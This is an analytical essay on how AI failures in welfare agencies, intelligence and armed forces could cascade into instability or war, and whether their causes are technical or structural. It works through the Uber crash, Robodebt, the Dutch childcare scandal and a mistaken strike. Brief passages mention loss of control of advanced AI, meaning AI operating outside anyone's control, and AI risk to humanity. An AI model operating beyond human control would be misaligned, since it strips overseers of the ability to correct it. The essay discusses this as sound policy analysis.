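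The number of failures still affects this risk. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems connected with nuclear forces have 10,000 failures a year that were not caused by earlier ones, and that each failure has a one in ten million chance of starting a nuclear war. The risk is then 0.1% a year, or about 5% over 50 years. If g were 0.5, there would be twice as many failures, and the annual risk would be 0.2%. Halving the chance that any one failure leads to war would cancel out this increase, and may be easier, since it requires better checks in only one part of the armed forces, rather than across the whole government.

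### Why states actually fail

Most research on why states collapse or fall into civil war does not cover AI, so it is a useful check on these arguments. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, working for the CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force, studied countries with more than 500,000 people from 1955 to 2003. They counted civil wars, genocides, and sudden losses of democracy or central authority, so the fall of the Dutch cabinet in 2021 would not have qualified.

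They found that 141 episodes began in about 7,500 country-years, a rate of 1.9%. They then compared the affected countries with stable ones in the same region and year, using data from two years before each episode. They tested many variables but needed only four to classify about 80% of cases correctly.

| Predictor | Comparison | Ratio of the odds of instability |
|---|---|---|
| Type of government | Partial democracy with factionalism, compared with full autocracy | 37 |
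| Conflict nearby | Four or more neighbours with armed conflict, compared with fewer | 22 |
| Infant mortality | Country at the 75th percentile, compared with the 25th | 6.6 |
| State-led discrimination | High level against at least one minority, compared with none at that level | 1.9 |

The margins of error are wide. The figure of 37, for instance, could plausibly be anything from 13.5 to 101. Several factors that other researchers had emphasised, including inequality, ethnic diversity and dependence on oil, did not improve the predictions.

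An AI failure would probably have the most effect through factionalism, in which rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all and refuse to compromise. Suppose software wrongly removed thousands of voters from the electoral roll, and most of them supported one party. In an already divided country, that party might refuse to accept the election result. If a partial democracy without factionalism has a 2% annual risk of instability, the model's odds ratios imply that factionalism would raise this to about 11%. But a single error is unlikely to create factions where there were none.

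AI failures are less likely to cause instability through the other predictors. A biased model could add to discrimination against a minority, as the Dutch risk-scoring model did, but Goldstone and colleagues counted only high levels of discrimination. Infant mortality probably reflects poverty and poor public services, and an AI failure would have to damage these for years to make much difference. An AI failure would have to help start wars in neighbouring countries to affect the number of neighbours in conflict.

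Goldstone and colleagues point out that prediction is not the same as explanation, and even their predictions had limits. When they tested the model on the years from 1995 to 2004, 18 of the 21 new episodes were in countries it had ranked in the riskiest fifth. But 233 of the 251 country-years in that group passed without a new episode, so most of the warnings were false, as they are in fraud detection, where the event is also rare.

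*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the model had performed best in that same decade and relatively poorly afterwards, and that the Arab uprisings did not fully explain the decline. It concluded that the causes of instability change over time. The absence of technology from the 2010 model is therefore only weak evidence that AI will not matter.

Goldstone and colleagues found no evidence that earlier episodes of instability raised the risk of new ones, which seems to suggest a low g for instability itself. However, they counted events less than five years apart as one episode, and about half of their episodes combined several kinds of instability, so any rapid chain would appear in their data as a single case. *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021) used years since the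 last instability event as one of only three predictors. Recent instability may therefore help to predict more of it, either because one crisis causes another or because the same weaknesses cause both.

### Democracies, autocracies and states at war

Strong democracies have the best-tested ways to stop a series of failures, including the courts, free press and elections that helped deal with Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal. Full democracies are not immune to violence, as Britain's place on Goldstone and colleagues' list for the conflict in Northern Ireland shows, but there is little reason to think an administrative error could lead to similar violence. A democracy's protection is much weaker for its secret systems, because citizens can't appeal against an error in an intelligence report as they can against a false debt. The value of g may therefore differ more between a welfare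 agency and an army in the same country than between two countries' welfare agencies.

Full autocracies were about as stable as full democracies in the data, but a government can be stable without correcting its errors. In China from 1958, local officials greatly exaggerated harvests, the government took grain based on their reports, and tens of millions of people starved, yet the Communist Party stayed in power. A faulty AI system could similarly harm many people without threatening the government, especially if nobody dared to report the fault. Kempkey and colleagues note that AI makes dissent easier to monitor and suppress, so it may even help such governments survive. They also cite research which found that dictatorships centred on one person are more likely to start military disputes. The greater danger may therefore be to other countries, since these rulers may not hear about a weapon's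 faults before relying on it.

Fragile states in conflict probably have the weakest stabilising loops. Goldstone and colleagues' model doesn't cover them, because it predicts new outbreaks and excludes countries where fighting is already under way. Kempkey and colleagues discuss them in a section on losing control of advanced AI, but much of their reasoning would also apply to ordinary malfunctions. Governments at war are short of time and money, so they may deploy AI hastily. They may also use it to replace officials who have fled, been killed or gone to the front, which leaves fewer people to notice its errors.

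Errors are also harder to correct in a war zone. Outsiders may not know about an error, may be unable to trace it to the AI system, or may have no safe way to reach the system and shut it down. If software for distributing food wrongly dropped a rebel-held district from its list, and there was no court or newspaper to investigate, people there could easily conclude that the government was starving them on purpose, and take up arms.

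Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their paper and give several reasons for doubt. Leaders at war may prefer reliable systems because a failure could be disastrous. AI could improve record-keeping and reduce corruption, particularly if it assists officials rather than replacing them. Satellite images and other public data could also make events in a war zone easier to see. War can also speed up learning where the state still functions. In Ukraine, it has cut the development time for new drone technology from years to months, although feedback from the battlefield mainly corrects faults that soldiers can see.

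These conditions could arise in many places. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. Some of these could draw in major powers, and an autonomous weapon that hit a major power's forces by mistake would add to the danger. The historical record is fairly reassuring, because the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposing sides in dozens of Cold War conflicts and none led to a direct war between them. But a few dozen cases can't rule out a moderate risk. If there were 36 such conflicts, for example, the chance of escalation in each could have been as high as 8%, and there would still have been about a 5% chance that none escalated. Kempkey and colleagues attribute the record partly to leaders having hours to decide and reliable ways to talk to each other, and they doubt that leaders will have both in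 wars fought with AI.

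## Are the causes structural or technical?

To reduce AI failures, a government has to decide how to divide its money and attention between technical and structural causes. Technical causes lie in the design, data or testing of a particular system, so the remedy is a better system. Structural causes lie in incentives, competition and institutions, so replacing one actor would leave the risk much the same. Most failures have both kinds of cause, and researchers disagree about which deserve more attention.

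### Looking beyond the last step

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential early research agenda, treated accidents as a technical matter, defining them as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine-learning systems when, for instance, developers specify the wrong objective. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected in 2019 that explaining harm as accident or misuse covers only the last step before it, when a system did something unintended or a person used it badly. Governments that explain harm this way write guidelines for engineers, restrict dangerous technology or punish the culprit. The causes often go back much further, which gives governments more chances to intervene.

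Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of European railways before the First World War. Moving an army by train depended on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent view, this helped turn a crisis in which many decisions were defensive into a general war. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as intended. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge.

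AI could change the setting in a similar way. For example, using AI to find a rival's hidden missiles could pressure the rival to escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system made an error or took part in the fighting.

The setting in which an AI system is developed can also make the system less safe. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the brake off. Commentators had first blamed the car's vision software. The engineers feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

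The official accident report, published nine months after their article, complicates the case. The car's software detected the victim, Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The operator, whose job was to watch the road, was looking at a phone. The investigators named this distraction as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety procedures. Better software, a more attentive operator or a company under less pressure might each have saved Herzberg's life.

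Zwetsloot and Dafoe test for a structural cause by imagining that one agent had behaved differently. If a more cautious engineer would have made the harm much less likely, explaining it as an accident may be enough. If the risk would have stayed about the same, the cause lies in the structure. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope was so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

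Legislatures, regulators and courts can change the pressures on a company like Uber, but nobody has similar authority over states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. An official can therefore understand the risk of accidents and still feel unable to avoid it.

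### A matter of degree

Clarke and Whittlestone argued in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that structural risk is primarily a perspective that one can apply to any risk. Some readers had treated it as a separate category from accidents and misuse. On Clarke and Whittlestone's view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how important structural causes are for a particular risk and how much that risk would fall if the incentives changed. They described the Uber crash as partly an accident, because the engineers showed some incompetence, and partly structural.

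Suppose that 2% of the reports an AI system writes are wrong and that reviewers, who are short of time, miss half of these. Then 1% of all reports are wrong and get through. Either a perfect system or perfect review would prevent all of the resulting harm, so each cause accounts for 100% of it, and we cannot say how much is technical. An agency can still compare remedies. Halving the system's errors or halving the share that reviewers miss would each cut the wrong reports that get through to 0.5% of the total, so the agency should choose whichever costs less.

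One of the two later became more doubtful about the term and wrote in a comment that it mostly adds an unnecessary abstraction. The useful point was that things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often through all three.

Critics can fairly complain that "structural" is too vague to test, because an analyst who looks hard enough will find an incentive behind almost any decision, and nobody can rerun a war with a different commander. A more precise version of the claim would compare the effect of changing the person with the effect of changing the conditions. Suppose a hurried commander has a 10% chance of approving a wrong target in a given month. A typical replacement would have a 9% chance, while the same commander with more staff and time would have a 3% chance. The cause would then be mainly structural, because changing the conditions would reduce the risk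 by 70% and changing the person would reduce it by 10%.

Researchers can measure such differences in experiments. One exploratory finding from the online race game, for example, was that players tended to copy their rivals, as we would expect if the causes were structural.

The test's result also depends on which actor one replaces. A different engineer at Uber would have faced the same pressures, but a different chief executive could have removed some of them. Anyone who calls a failure structural should therefore say whose behaviour they are holding fixed.

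*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Dafoe co-wrote, adds a criterion that is easier to apply. A mistake involves a short series of outputs, during which the wider setting stays roughly the same, whereas a structural harm develops slowly enough that people could in principle counteract it. By this criterion, the false report about the Chinese ship was a mistake, while Robodebt, which ran for more than four years, looks structural. But duration is an imperfect guide to causes, because an ordinary software bug can also last for years, as happened in the Post Office's Horizon system.

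Published lists of AI risks reflect the same difficulty. *The AI risk repository* (2024) sorted risks from many earlier documents by cause. The documents attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems, 38% to people and 20% to something else or to no clear cause. They presented 35% as intentional, 35% as unintentional and about 30% as neither. These figures measure how writers describe risks, so we can't infer from them what causes most harm.

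The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a category for malfunctions, which covers unreliable systems and loss of control, meaning AI that operates outside anyone's control. Its category for systemic risks covers the effects of widespread use on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices, which is narrower than what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by structure. Pressure to put speed before safety is in neither category, because the report treats it as an obstacle to managing risks rather than a risk itself. The report also warns that the EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models. Two officials who call a risk systemic may therefore mean different things.

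### Accidents and blame

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) asked people to stop dividing risks into accidents and misuse without caveats. He was writing about AI that could destroy humanity, and he thinks the large majority of that risk is structural, like climate change. He objects that "accident" makes such a disaster sound unpredictable, when the developers should have known better and some of them almost certainly did, and that "misuse" suggests somebody wanted it to happen. He thinks the danger comes mostly from people who accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

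*The AI Risk Spectrum* uses "accident" in the sense Krueger dislikes, for failures that happen even though developers meant well and followed reasonable safety practices. That definition would exclude the Uber crash, because engineers had knowingly turned off a brake.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and the lead author of the Google DeepMind paper, replied that the words can have the opposite effect. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, while "structural" suggests to Shah that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Another commenter pointed out that the official inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame.

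Krueger called Shah's reply a good point and accepted that there could be a rhetorical case for avoiding "structural", but he still thought the word was often the better description of reality. He argued that people who hear "accident" may conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that will push them to be less careful. He later added that he objects less to the words themselves than to treating accidents and misuse as the only two options.

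The two sides disagree partly about what a word suggests, which surveys could settle, but the Boeing case supports both. Boeing's software could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, which is a technical defect, and two crashes killed 346 people. The company had developed the plane to compete with a new Airbus model, which is a structural pressure, though few would say that the competition excused Boeing.

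Leaders sometimes use structure as an excuse. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser wanted to send the German army east against Russia and avoid a war with France. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him that the army's deployment could not be changed at such short notice. The general who had run the army's railway section, annoyed by the implied criticism, later published a book to prove that the change had been possible. If he was right, the railways constrained Germany less than Moltke claimed.

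The law has a finer scale than accident and misuse, and this scale came up in the discussions of both posts. It runs from intent to harm foreseen as a side effect, recklessness (knowing there was a chance of harm), negligence (a duty to have known) and true accident. This scale lets us describe the pressure on someone and still judge what they did. An analyst who trusts a fluent chatbot may be negligent. An official who reads legal advice that a scheme may be unlawful, and goes ahead without resolving the question, is knowingly taking a chance.

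Technical and individual explanations can also let the powerful escape blame. Prosecutors in Arizona decided not to charge Uber over the crash, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Holding senior people responsible can be a structural remedy too, because it changes their successors' incentives.

### When a technical fix is enough

Some hazards have a technical remedy that makes people's incentives matter less. *System safety* (2018) gives an example from nuclear plants, where radioactive solutions can start a chain reaction if workers bring too much of them together. Managers can reduce the risk by training and supervising staff. Engineers can nearly eliminate it, even when workers are tired or rushed, by storing the solutions in containers that physically cannot be placed close together.

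*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives similar reasons for optimism about ordinary mistakes. It says standard safety engineering should work about as well for AI mistakes as for human ones, and recommends making models more capable, using checks to block unsafe actions, deploying gradually and keeping AI out of extremely high-stakes situations. However, the paper defines "severe" harm as harm to humanity as a whole, so a bombed school would not count. It also makes an exception for military uses, where competitive pressure could lead states to deploy AI despite the risks. Its account is therefore mainly technical, but relies on a structural explanation for armed forces.

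A remedy also has to keep working when people find it inconvenient. Uber's engineers turned off the emergency brake in its cars, and the US military's procedure for vetting targets was optional. A partial improvement in safety can even increase the total risk if it leads competing states to deploy a system they had been holding back. The nuclear containers avoid these problems because nobody gains by bypassing them.

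### The view that ordinary institutions will cope

Perhaps neither explanation requires anything unusual. The best-known argument for this is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, because inventing a method, building applications and getting people to adopt them happen at different speeds. People and organisations would stay in control, and controlling AI would become a growing part of many jobs. In the journalist Derek Thompson's summary, new technologies normally go through an early period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up.

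According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor would treat AI safety like cybersecurity, as a continuous effort to find and fix particular weaknesses. They also think the pressures for safety differ between industries, and discuss aviation and self-driving cars. The history of self-driving cars gives them some support, because carelessness was expensive for both Uber and General Motors. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024, a year after one of them dragged a pedestrian and California suspended Cruise's permits.

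*AI is not normal technology* replies that a technology whose effects arrive gradually at first isn't necessarily like earlier ones. This is logically right, but the main weakness of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as a guide to military AI is that it explicitly excludes the subject, because of its classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. Few of the forces that punished Uber and Cruise apply to a targeting system. The people it harms are often foreigners who cannot easily sue or switch to a competitor, and a regulator may not know that an error has happened.

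The Pentagon has also adopted AI quickly. More than half of its staff used the GenAI.mil portal within a year of its opening. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that many of them use it only to draft emails, and that deeper changes will take longer. Still, an institution that needs years to adjust may have little time to do so once most of its staff have the tools.

Their argument holds up better for welfare agencies. Courts, journalists and inquiries stopped Robodebt and the harsh Dutch benefit rule, and in that sense ordinary institutions coped. But they took years, and the people affected suffered most of the harm in the meantime. A state can survive a period of safety chaos that ruins thousands of its citizens, so whether this counts as coping depends on whether we mean the state or those citizens.

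### System safety

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats technology and organisation as parts of one system rather than choosing between them. She defines accidents, as quoted in *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016), as the result of inadequate control or enforcement of limits on behaviour at every level, from development to daily operation. Leveson (2004) argued that explaining an accident as a chain of events works well when a physical part breaks in a fairly simple system, but less well for modern systems. Psych Safety's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, a summary of her paper, points out that investigators choose where to stop tracing the chain backwards, usually at a convenient point. Components can also cause harm in combination even when each works as designed.

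Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* applies the method to a friendly-fire accident. In April 1994 two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The pilots mistook them for Iraqi aircraft. The book also examines the crew of the radar plane that was supposed to control the airspace, and the higher levels of command. The helicopters were using the wrong identification code because nobody had told their crews to change it. Their radios could not communicate with the fighters' more advanced ones. The fighter pilots had expected to be the first aircraft in the area that day. Punishing the pilots would have left all of these problems in place.

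An investigator could apply the same method to the Minab strike by starting with a limit such as "do not attack a building without recent evidence of how people use it", then asking what should have enforced that limit at each level.

- The target database could have received the analyst's note of 2019, but the two systems had no link.
- Maven could have flagged old intelligence, as some staff expected, but apparently it did not do so.
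- Reviewers could have looked for newer evidence, but they were working through more than 1,000 targets within days.
- Commanders could have insisted on vetting every target and kept more than one specialist in civilian harm.
- The Pentagon could have replaced the database on time.

This list contains both technical and structural failures, and fixing any one of the first three might have saved the school.

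Leveson's approach also offers an alternative to both sides of the older argument between Perrow, who thought accidents inevitable in complex and tightly coupled systems, and the researchers who admired high-reliability organisations. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept Perrow's warning that backup devices can themselves cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, melting part of the core. But they think Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered hardly any other way to improve safety. Designers can often simplify a system or separate its parts. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct a mistake.

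They are more critical of the high-reliability researchers, who had studied aircraft carriers in peacetime. A peacetime crew can cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence, so safety rarely conflicts with its other goals. In war, the carrier is part of a larger military plan, which may require speed. They also distinguish reliability from safety, because people can do their jobs very reliably and still cause an accident if they are rewarded for something other than safety. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, for example, NASA sent shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down to a construction deadline for the space station.

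Recent writers have applied this tradition to AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that AI developers pay too little attention to designs that remove a hazard altogether. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) warns that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure. Its evidence is three past technological disasters, a limited sample because it would exclude organisations that drifted in the same way without a disaster.

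System safety has weaknesses too. An investigator who knows the outcome will nearly always find a missing control, and the method doesn't settle how much to spend on each control. Dulac and colleagues admit that engineers cannot decide how much risk is acceptable, because this is partly a moral and political question. The method also works best when a higher authority can impose limits on everyone below it, as a legislature can for a welfare agency. No such authority exists above the United States and China, so the two governments would have to agree on the limits themselves.

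### Two questions about four cases

Two questions help separate the explanations. Would a better AI system or better software have prevented the harm? Would another competent actor in the same position probably have done the same? The answers in the table are judgements, and new evidence could change several of them.

| Case | Would a better system have prevented it? | Would another competent actor probably have done the same? |
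|---|---|---|
| Minab | Not by recognising images better, but perhaps by comparing the old entry with recent images | Reviewers: probably. Commanders and officials who set the pace and cut staff: uncertain |
| Chinese ship | Probably, if the chatbot had not misidentified the cargo | The analyst: quite possibly. Whoever could have set rules for AI-written reports: less likely |
| Robodebt | No, because the software applied the rule it was given. A lawful rule would have prevented it | Junior staff: probably. Ministers and senior officials: doubtful, since lawyers had warned the government |
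| Dutch childcare benefit | Mostly no, though a fairer model would have spread the harm more evenly | Staff: probably. Judges and politicians: many did so for years |

Of the four cases, the Chinese ship best fits a technical explanation, because the chain of events began with a real malfunction. But the reports of similar errors elsewhere suggest that other analysts would have made the same mistake. Individual skill probably still matters, since the West Point cadets resisted wrong AI advice better than comparable civilians.

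The Minab strike strongly suggests a structural cause, because several groups of specialists reviewed the target and none of them stopped the strike. Their reviews were not independent tests, since they all relied on the same old record. But the planners of the Belgrade embassy bombing made much the same error long before Maven existed.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is what happens if one agent behaves differently. The two welfare scandals are something like a natural experiment, because one agent in each did so. Sandra Palmen in the Netherlands and Terry Carney in Australia both identified unlawful conduct in 2017, and the schemes continued. Neither had the power to stop them, so this is strong evidence that people in their position could not change the outcome by acting differently, but weak evidence about ministers.

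Neither explanation fully accounts for Robodebt. Its designers were under pressure to find savings, and Michigan's MiDAS system used a similar shortcut, so the temptation was not unique to Australia. But structural pressures alone do not explain the corrupt conduct of two officials, and technical faults explain it even less. The Dutch scandal is the most structural of the four cases, because the tax authority, the highest administrative court and parliament all supported a harsh approach for years, encouraged by a public outcry over fraud.

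### What each explanation recommends

The two explanations lead to different remedies for the same problem, though they are rarely incompatible.

| Problem | Technical remedy | Structural remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a fact in an intelligence report | Train it to answer "cannot determine" when the evidence is unclear | Label AI-written passages and give analysts time to check the sources |
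| A target database is out of date | Compare every entry with recent images automatically | Make vetting compulsory and restore the civilian-harm team |
| A rule creates false debts | Test the software on past cases with known answers | Publish tribunal rulings and make the agency prove each debt |
| A rival may field weapons after little testing | Build weapons that fail safely | Agree on common rules for testing and conduct |

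Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that governments should bring social scientists and historians into AI policy, because they study how bad outcomes come about without anyone wanting them. They also argue that governments should work on shared rules and institutions, since no single company or country can change the incentives alone. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as evidence that rivals can cooperate. The Montreal Protocol is still in force, but the United States withdrew from the missile treaty in 2002.

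People who favour the accident view want some of the same things. *AI Accidents*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends sharing information about accidents and near misses, funding safety research, investing in standards and testing, and working across borders. Engineers need incident reports to find out how systems fail, and regulators need them to find out which agencies cut corners. An agency that must publish its failures also has more reason to prevent them.

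Testing standards also address both technical and structural causes. A test finds defects, and if every supplier has to pass it, none can gain an advantage by skipping it. Planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them works similarly, because the result depends on the software, the reviewer and the deadline together. A poor result would justify a repair even before anyone knew which of the three had caused it.

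The technical and structural explanations conflict when money is short or when a repair becomes a reason to relax other checks. If the causes are technical, the problem behind the Minab strike would be largely solved once Palantir's new tools could flag inconsistent intelligence. If they are structural, commanders would use the time saved to approve more targets, which could cancel out part of the gain. The Pentagon could find out which explanation is right by comparing how long reviewers spend on each target, and how many planted errors they catch, before and after the tools arrive.
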